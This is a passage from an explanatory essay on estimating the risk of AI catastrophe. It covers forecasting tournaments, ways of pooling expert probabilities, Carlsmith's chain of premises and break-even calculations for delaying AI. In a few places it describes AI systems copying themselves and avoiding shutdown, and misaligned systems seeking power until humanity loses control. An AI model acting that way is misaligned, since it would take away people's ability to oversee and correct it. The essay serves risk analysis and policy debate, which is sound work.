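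Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

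The experts' median estimate of the chance of mass death by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 running from 0.25% to 12%.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. According to the tournament report, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could win money by persuading others.

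People who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risks. The best fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. If people with this skill also forecast events more accurately, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the experts' top fifth was only five people, and the superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another's answers. That could be because they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

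### Eight more weeks of argument

The participants might have continued to disagree because they hadn't understood one another. In April and May 2023, the institute tested this with 22 people, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical, in what it called an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

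The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between them. The concerned participants were recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They don't represent AI experts in general, so the gap measures only the disagreement between two selected groups.

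Both groups looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. Repeating the exercise after the attack on Hugging Face would show whether real incidents move sceptics as much as they predicted.

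The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The timing matters a great deal when deciding whether to slow AI now, because someone who expects the danger in four centuries has little reason to give up benefits today.

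They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought it would remain hard to kill everyone. The concerned participants pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, they drove many large mammals to extinction, and feared that a more intelligent AI could do the same to us. The concerned group were more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Benchmark results in 2030 will not settle which of these starting points is better.

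### How the forecasts have turned out so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had also lost to simple rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

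Superforecasters and experts both did badly at predicting AI progress. They had stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI systems scored far higher than most participants expected. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

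The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so these results don't show that the AI experts are closer to the truth about extinction. The forecasters also didn't always underestimate the pace of change. They were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air and about the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity.

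Later panels also underestimated AI, though less consistently. The median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. One of OpenAI's models reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

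In contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a survey's median forecast for 2025 was right or nearly right on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated public attention to AI. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or a single year may be easier to predict than three.

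### What faster progress implies about catastrophe

AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is powerful, it does enormous harm, either by its own actions or through someone's use of it, and people fail to stop it. Benchmark results are mostly evidence of how powerful AI is.

The tournament gives an idea of how much that matters. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had given a median of 0.225% in the tournament for human extinction from AI by 2100. The survey asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor, or would transform the economy just as much. Their median for extinction from any cause rose to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that such AI was coming, correcting the mistake would raise their estimate about fourfold and still leave it well below the experts'.

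The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically valuable thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The sceptics expected long delays between clever AI and AI that could run the world, and expected society to respond better than the concerned participants did.

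However, the benchmark results weaken the sceptics' case somewhat. A forecast that such AI will arrive "by 2070" covers both 2030 and 2069, and society would have much less time to prepare for the earlier date. LEAP's experts gave higher risks for rapid progress than for slow progress. The mathematics results are also evidence against the assumption of gradual change that helped keep the sceptics' estimates low. But more capable AI might also help people repair security flaws and study alignment, so moving from a wrong forecast about mathematics to a higher probability of extinction requires an argument for the steps in between.

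### What these forecasts are good for

Forecasts can rank dangers better than they can measure them. Someone who exaggerates every rare risk tenfold can still put them in the right order. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.0043% from natural causes such as asteroids. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, they ranked nuclear weapons above AI, at 4% and 2.13%. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the probabilities, but both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among these risks. Such a ranking could still mislead if forecasters exaggerate the risk from AI more than other risks.

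A range of forecasts is more useful than its midpoint. An official who hears only "3%" doesn't learn that half the experts' forecasts fall outside the range from 0.25% to 12%. If a policy makes sense throughout that range, the official doesn't have to decide which forecast is right, but if it makes sense only near the top, the official needs a reason to believe the experts who gave the higher forecasts.

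Repeated forecasts can also reveal change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some newspapers still denied that it would happen. Such comparisons work best when similar people keep answering the same question. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put mass death from AI by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 2% or 10%, depending on the pace of progress. The panels were different and LEAP's question was conditional, so those figures don't show that experts became less worried.

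AI systems may soon make such tracking cheaper. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. Forecasting the effect of a slowdown is harder because it requires predicting what would happen under different policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts think these systems still trail the best superforecasters.

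None of these uses requires an exact probability, but some proposed rules do. Under AI Futures Project's cap of 1% risk a month, assessors would have to distinguish a company with a 1% risk from one with a 0.1% risk. Honest, well-informed assessors could easily disagree by more than that, and nobody could prove which of them was right. A rule could instead depend on something observable, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, because the results come soon enough to check.

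## How can a rough probability be built from expert opinion?

A probability built from expert opinion is most useful if other people can repeat the calculation with their own inputs.

The example below uses five invented experts, who disagree less than real experts do. They put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

### Fixing the question and the panel

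Combining estimates makes sense only if they answer the same question. The question here is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment by 2100, given whatever policies the experts expect. That rules out most published figures, including those from the Delphi study and LEAP. The closest match is the AI Impacts question about the next 100 years, which had a median answer of 5%.

An estimate for one outcome can set a limit on the probability of another. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for a disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. Almost any such disaster would also count as extinction or disempowerment, so those experts should put the probability of that broader outcome at 3% or more. Their 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity isn't an upper limit on that probability, because an AI takeover might kill nobody.

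The estimate also depends on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the invented panel, replacing the expert who said 0.1% with another who says 20% raises the median from 5% to 20%. Replacing the expert who said 60% with another who says 1% instead lowers it from 5% to 1%. It is therefore best to choose the panel before seeing anyone's answers.

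Someone who can question experts directly can also use IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the procedure used in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each expert studies the same material and gives a first estimate alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses its biggest disagreements, and everyone submits a revised estimate. Keeping the first estimates as well would show how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.

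### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The five estimates have a mean of 17.2% and a median of 5%. A third way to combine them, the geometric mean of odds, is popular among forecasters. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the five experts' odds and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.046, which is a probability of 4.4%.

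| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest falls to 0.001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Highest rises to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

As in the surveys, the most worried expert dominates the mean, which is almost the same whether the least worried expert says one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Very small probabilities strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. The median discards whatever the experts at both extremes know.

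The right way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the mean is exactly right when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to have meant either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. In the same way, if one of the five experts understands AI correctly and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 17.2%.

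*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and it is unclear which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean also gives the right number of expected deaths. If there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the chance of catastrophe is at least 5%, however low the second expert's estimate is.

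The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar doubt that this describes real forecasters. They think people usually disagree because they have different information or use it differently, not because they make random errors in measuring the same thing.

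Research on forecasting tends to favor taking the geometric mean of odds and then applying an adjustment called extremising, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as the state of the art. But this combination has succeeded largely on questions about events such as elections and conflicts, where researchers could soon check the answers. A rule that works well in one setting can do badly in another. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, multiplying two forecasters' odds gave the best possible results when each had independent evidence, but did worse than answering 50% every time when only one of two interpretations applied.

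Disagreement about AI looks more like the second situation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The mean is the better choice if one camp is right and the other is wrong. But it treats each camp's share of the panel as the probability that the camp is right, even though that share depends on who was invited to the survey. The median is a reasonable starting point for the rest of the example, as long as the mean appears beside it.

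### When to push the result towards 0 or 1

Extremising moves a combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. An example from Satopää and colleagues shows why it can help. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and somebody draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads and correctly put the chance that the coin has two heads at two-thirds. Their combined forecast should stay at two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but rise to four-fifths if they saw different flips, because two flips landing heads are stronger evidence than one.

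Both forecasters report two-thirds in either case, so we can't tell from the reports alone how much to extremise. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), an average of forecasts from close collaborators needs little extremising, while one from widely different sources needs a lot. AI researchers who have read the same papers are more like close collaborators.

Whether extremising should raise or lower the panel's estimate depends on what the experts believed before they saw their evidence. Squaring the odds, a simple way to extremise, turns the panel's 4.4% into 0.2%. This assumes that the experts started at 50% and their evidence lowered the estimate to 4.4%. If they started at 0.5% and their evidence raised it to 4.4%, the combined figure should be higher than 4.4%.

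For two experts with independent evidence and a shared starting probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the formula

combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose both experts say 5%. If they relied on independent evidence, the combined probability is 0.3% if they both started at 50%, and 36% if they both started at 0.5%. If they relied on exactly the same evidence, it stays at 5%. Since nobody knows where AI experts started or how much of their evidence they share, it is safer not to extremise.

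### Discounting for reliability

A reader who half trusts the panel can combine its forecast with a prior, meaning the probability the reader would give without having heard from the experts. If r is the weight on the panel,

discounted risk = r × panel's estimate + (1 − r) × prior.

With a panel estimate of 5%, a prior of 0.5% and r = 0.5, the weighted average is 2.75%, calculated as in the Cambridge example. Here r is the probability that we should use the panel's estimate rather than the prior.

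Distrusting experts lowers the risk estimate less than many sceptics might expect. Someone who gives the panel's 5% estimate only a one in ten chance of being right, and is otherwise sure the risk is zero, should still put the risk at 0.5%. To reach 0.01%, they would have to give the panel a one in 500 chance. Distrusting the panel can also raise the estimate, if the reader's prior is higher than the panel's figure.

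The prior is hard to justify because it depends on which past cases seem relevant. One approach is to count earlier technologies and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has never happened in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. Someone who counts 198 major technologies, none of which ended or permanently disempowered humanity, gets 0.5%, while someone who thinks only 18 were powerful enough to be comparable gets 5%. The record is also bound to look reassuring, since nobody would be left to count if an earlier technology had killed everyone.

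The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration looked instead at the large mammals that humans wiped out, which leads to a much higher prior.

Whichever cases the reader chooses, the prior must cover the same outcome and deadline as the panel's forecast, and it must not already reflect expert opinion. Suppose a reader's prior was 0.1% and rose to 0.5% after they heard Hinton's warnings. Combining the 0.5% with the panel's forecast would count expert opinion twice.

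### Recovering the risk at full speed

The panel's 5% includes futures in which governments or companies slow AI down. To find the no-slowdown risk, we can rearrange the formula for a forecast that mixes the two futures:

no-slowdown risk = (P − q × slowdown risk) / (1 − q).

If a panel forecasts a 5% risk of AI catastrophe and assumes a 40% chance of a slowdown, the risk without a slowdown can be calculated from the risk with one. If the risk with a slowdown is 2%, futures with a slowdown contribute 0.8 percentage points (40% of 2%) to the forecast. The other 4.2 points come from the 60% of futures without a slowdown, so the risk in those futures is 4.2/0.6, or 7%.

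It is better to make this correction before the reliability discount, because q and the slowdown risk are the panel's estimates, not the reader's. If the reader's 0.5% prior already assumes full speed, weighting it equally with the 7% gives a no-slowdown risk of 3.75%.

Surveys rarely include a question about q, so it usually has to be guessed. The same 5% forecast implies a no-slowdown risk of 5.3% if the panel thought a slowdown had a 10% chance, and 17% if it thought the chance was 80%. The formula can also expose inconsistent guesses. For example, a 5% forecast is incompatible with an 80% chance of a slowdown that leaves a 10% risk, because the slowdown cases alone would contribute 8 percentage points.

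The corrected figure may still be too low. If governments slow AI down mainly after frightening accidents, the 7% mostly covers futures in which AI looked safe. Developing AI at full speed would be riskier in futures where it didn't look safe.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

An estimate built from arguments can serve as a check on one built from opinions. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the danger into six steps:

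- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act on their own.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage.
- This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- The result is an existential catastrophe.

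Each of the six steps has a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these probabilities gives the total. Bates reports in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that Carlsmith's total was about 5% by 2070 and that he later raised it to about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a total that is too low, because people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If every step really has a 95% chance and a cautious person writes 85%, the total for six steps falls from 74% to 38%. People may also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If misaligned AI systems have already done great damage without anyone stopping them, that suggests people are bad at stopping them, so the next step should get a higher probability.

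Such a chain also covers only one route to disaster. Suppose loss of control has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, deliberate misuse 3%, and everything else 2%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.7%, almost double the figure for loss of control alone. But if misuse and the other causes lead to catastrophe only when loss of control does too, the total stays at 5%.

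### How Bates reached 1.6%

Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk about a similar chain of steps. He assumed somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. He replaced Carlsmith's first step with the probability that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. The average answers for the six steps were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. When he asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, the average was 23.2%, so dividing the question into steps lowered the estimate only modestly.

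He then wrote a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. He ran it 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, because a single very low answer makes the whole product small. The geometric mean of odds across all the simulations was 1.6%.

The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. If there is an even chance of ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average of five billion is a poor guide to whether we should see any. But a probability of catastrophe already measures how likely the event is. If there is an even chance that the risk is 1% or 39%, the overall risk is the average, 20%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 7.4%.

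In about 5% of Bates's simulations, the risk was 50% or more. Those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than his headline figure of 1.6%. He acknowledges that the simple average is much higher than the headline figure, and says he cares more about the spread of results than about any single number. He has good reason to, since a 1% risk calls for different policies from a 50% risk, and it would be valuable to know which we face.

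Picking each step's answer separately causes another problem, which Bates also acknowledges. In a two-step chain, an optimist might give 10% for each step and a pessimist 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two combinations of 9% each, which lowers the mean to 25%. If containment is likely to be hard when alignment is, the mixed combinations get too much weight.

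Bates's 18.7% also leaves out misuse, because he was estimating only the risk from out-of-control AI. By his respondents' averages, there is a 27% chance that AGI arrives, people have strong incentives to use it, alignment proves hard, and somebody then orders it to cause a catastrophe. If one in five of those orders succeeded, misuse would add about five percentage points to his total.

### Survival stories

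In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include an AI government that leaves people free in their private lives. The estimate covers a period of a few thousand years.

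Because one of the protections is itself a ban, their totals aren't no-slowdown risks. Removing it gives the last column of this table.

| Person | Chance that each protection works (barriers, ban, goals, oversight) | Risk of destruction | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
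| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, but they don't claim that any of these people is right. Suppose there is at most an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, the chance that good goals or oversight saves us if AI does become that powerful must be more than 75%. This is a useful test for anyone who gives a very low risk, because they have to say what they expect to save us.

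Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be a fifth way to survive. Adding it would lower all of their model's risk estimates, whereas adding a missing route to disaster to Carlsmith's model would raise his.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses another chain of four probabilities, but its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of them. The paper presents illustrative scenarios alongside the public estimates of people such as LeCun, so it does not independently check those estimates.

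Carlsmith's 5 to 10%, Cappelen and colleagues' 12.5% for a moderate optimist and Bates's 18.7% are all higher than the 3.75% from the worked example. The estimates also differ somewhat in scope. Carlsmith allows for the possibility that nobody builds such AI by 2070, Bates assumes that somebody does, and Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years for the disaster to happen. But much of the gap exists because the worked example gives half the weight to a prior of 0.5%. A reader who wants to keep 3.75% should be able to name a step in these arguments that deserves a much lower probability. Otherwise the prior or its weight should change.

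### Which choices matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time, starting from 3.75%. When the panel's forecast changes, the slowdown risk stays at two-fifths of the forecast, the same ratio as 2% to 5%.

| Choice | In the example | Change that lowers the answer | Change that raises the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the panel | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | Replace the 60% with a second 1%: **1.0%** | Replace the 0.1% with a second 20%: **14.3%** |
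| Way of combining | Median | Geometric mean of odds: **3.3%**; with the odds squared: **0.4%** | Mean: **12.3%** |
| Weight on the panel | 50% | 10%: **1.2%** | 90%: **6.4%** |
| Chance of a slowdown in the panel's forecast | 40% | 10%: **2.9%** | 80%: **8.8%** |
| Slowdown risk | 2% | 5%: **2.8%** | 0%: **4.4%** |
| Reader's prior | 0.5% | 0.01%: **3.5%** | 5%: **6.0%** |

The estimate depends most on who is on the panel and how their answers are combined. Changing either can move the result more than tenfold, although a larger panel would depend less on any one member. If the prior and the panel get equal weight, dividing the prior by 50 barely changes the result, because the panel's 7% accounts for most of it. The prior matters much more to someone who gives the panel little weight.

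Several choices can also be wrong in the same direction. The estimated risk without a slowdown is about 0.1% using the less worried panel, a 10% weight on that panel, a 10% chance of a slowdown and a prior of 0.01%. It is about 62% using the more worried panel, a 90% weight, an 80% chance of a slowdown and a prior of 5%.

Changing one choice at a time gives estimates from 0.4% to about 14%, or from 1% if we rule out squaring the odds. Few people would defend every choice at either end, but reporting only 3.75% would hide how much the estimate depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. The range isn't a confidence interval, and nobody can say how likely the true figure is to fall inside it. Someone who has to place a bet still needs one number, and should publish the inputs with it so that others can see which ones they dispute.

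## How large must the risk be to outweigh the cost of delay?

The no-slowdown risk of 3.75% from the worked example could be ample reason for a slowdown or far too little, depending on how much of it a slowdown would remove and on what people would lose by waiting. The simplest comparison uses expected value, which multiplies each harm by its probability. On this test, a slowdown is worth its cost if

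risk reduction × loss from catastrophe > cost of delay.

Dividing both sides by the loss gives

break-even risk reduction = cost of delay / loss from catastrophe.

The cost of delay and the loss from a catastrophe must be in the same unit, which can be money, lives or years of life. Some people reject expected value when the probabilities are disputed, but they still need to know what a delay would cost.

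### An example in money

Economists put a price on safety by asking what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

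Suppose, for illustration, that a woman earns $90,000 a year and that delaying AI for a year would leave her income 2% lower in every later year. This could happen if AI adds two percentage points to annual growth and the delay postpones that increase by a year. Ignoring any other growth in her income, she loses $1,800 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, which treats $105 next year as worth $100 today, losing $1,800 every year forever is equivalent to losing $1,800/0.05, or $36,000, today. Dividing $36,000 by $10 million gives 0.36%, so the delay breaks even for her if it lowers her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.36 percentage points.

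If the delay cost her 8% of her income instead of 2%, break-even would be 1.44 points. With a 2% loss and a 2% discount rate, it would be 0.9 points.

The size of the catastrophe matters as much. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, she would have a one in ten chance of dying, so the delay would have to lower the probability of that disaster by 3.6 percentage points. If humans lost control but she survived, she would first have to decide how bad that would be compared with death.

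Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates a narrower cost, the value of the AI services customers would lose while companies moved computing power into safety research. In one scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If those services were worth a fifth of a $90,000 income, the loss would be $11,700 and the break-even would be about 0.12 percentage points. Gan measures the services and the risk in separate units and doesn't make this conversion.

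### An example in lives

Lost income doesn't include the benefit Amodei stresses most, curing disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die each day from all causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, then delaying it by a year would mean 31 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.37 percentage points.

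This figure is close to the answer in money only by coincidence. The two examples count different losses, so a delay that caused both would need to lower the risk by about 0.73 points.

New treatments need trials and factories, so AI would not prevent half of all deaths immediately. But if a year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year, the total loss is still one full year of the eventual benefit, spread over the years in which the treatments come into use.

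Counting years of life instead of lives can change the break-even risk. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. Bostrom puts the average remaining life at about 40 years. If a cure gave each person it saved ten more years, a year's delay would lose 0.37% of ten years, or 0.037 years per person alive. Extinction would take 40 years from the average person, so the break-even risk would be 0.037 divided by 40, or only 0.09 percentage points.

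If AI could reverse aging, however, an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would have equally long lives ahead of them. Preventing a death would then save as many years of life as a death in the catastrophe would destroy, so break-even would return to 0.37 points. It would approach 0.75 points if AI prevented nearly all deaths instead of half. How much harm a person thinks delay would do therefore depends heavily on whether they expect better medicine or an end to aging.

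### The smallest risk that could justify a delay

If a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe without a slowdown, that risk has to be at least 3.7% for the reduction to reach 0.37 percentage points. If the delay removes half the risk, 0.74% is enough, and if it removes only a hundredth, even 30% is too low.

The 3.75% risk from the worked example therefore barely justifies a year's delay if the delay removes a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject a year's delay on these assumptions, even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Hinton's 10% would justify a year's delay if the delay removed more than about a twenty-seventh of the risk. A two-year delay does roughly twice as much harm, so it has to reduce the risk by twice as many percentage points.

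### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a society that can use AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, at a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and can stop whenever it likes. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A year of 10% growth is then worth a risk of at most 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

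If the risk is 2% a year, the society should stop at once. If it is 1%, the answer depends on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction.

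Jones invented the 1% and 2% risks to show how the calculation works. By the same calculation, the AI Futures Project's proposed risk cap of 1% a month, or about 11% a year, would be far too high unless AI brought benefits well beyond 10% growth.

Longer lives could be such a benefit. In a fuller model, society can either forgo AI forever and have consumption grow by 2% a year, or use AI and face a one-time risk of extinction at the start. This table shows the highest risk worth accepting. In the column for longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

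| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. Jones points out that health gains and extinction can be measured in the same units, since both change people's chances of being alive.

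These limits apply to a choice between using AI and giving it up forever, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. With a risk aversion of 2 and longer lives, Jones's equations imply that a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to about 9.5%. Someone can therefore accept his 29% limit and still favor waiting a year if that lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to the model, and some of them are worthwhile in the results from his corrected code.

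The half-point is close to the 0.37 points in the example about lives, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure, because both calculations assume that AI would save a few people in every thousand each year.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer. He compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. To avoid that risk, Americans cut back on activity and gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total yearly output. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

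In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them.

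Spending at the 15.8% level fails the break-even test. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model in this March 2025 draft appears to include ten years of spending in the effect on risk, but only one year in the cost.

Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, is easier to defend. Ten years of that spending would cost $8,500 per person and break even if it reduced the risk by 0.085 percentage points. In his main example it would reduce the risk by only about 0.03 points, so it would have to work two or three times as well as he assumes to break even. That is plausible if the first projects are the most productive.

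Governments could also fund research as an alternative to delay. If research costing $8,500 per person removed as much risk as a delay costing $36,000, a government should fund the research first and consider a slowdown only for the remaining risk.

### When to build superintelligence if only living people count

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to playing Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, so refusing the operation isn't safe either.

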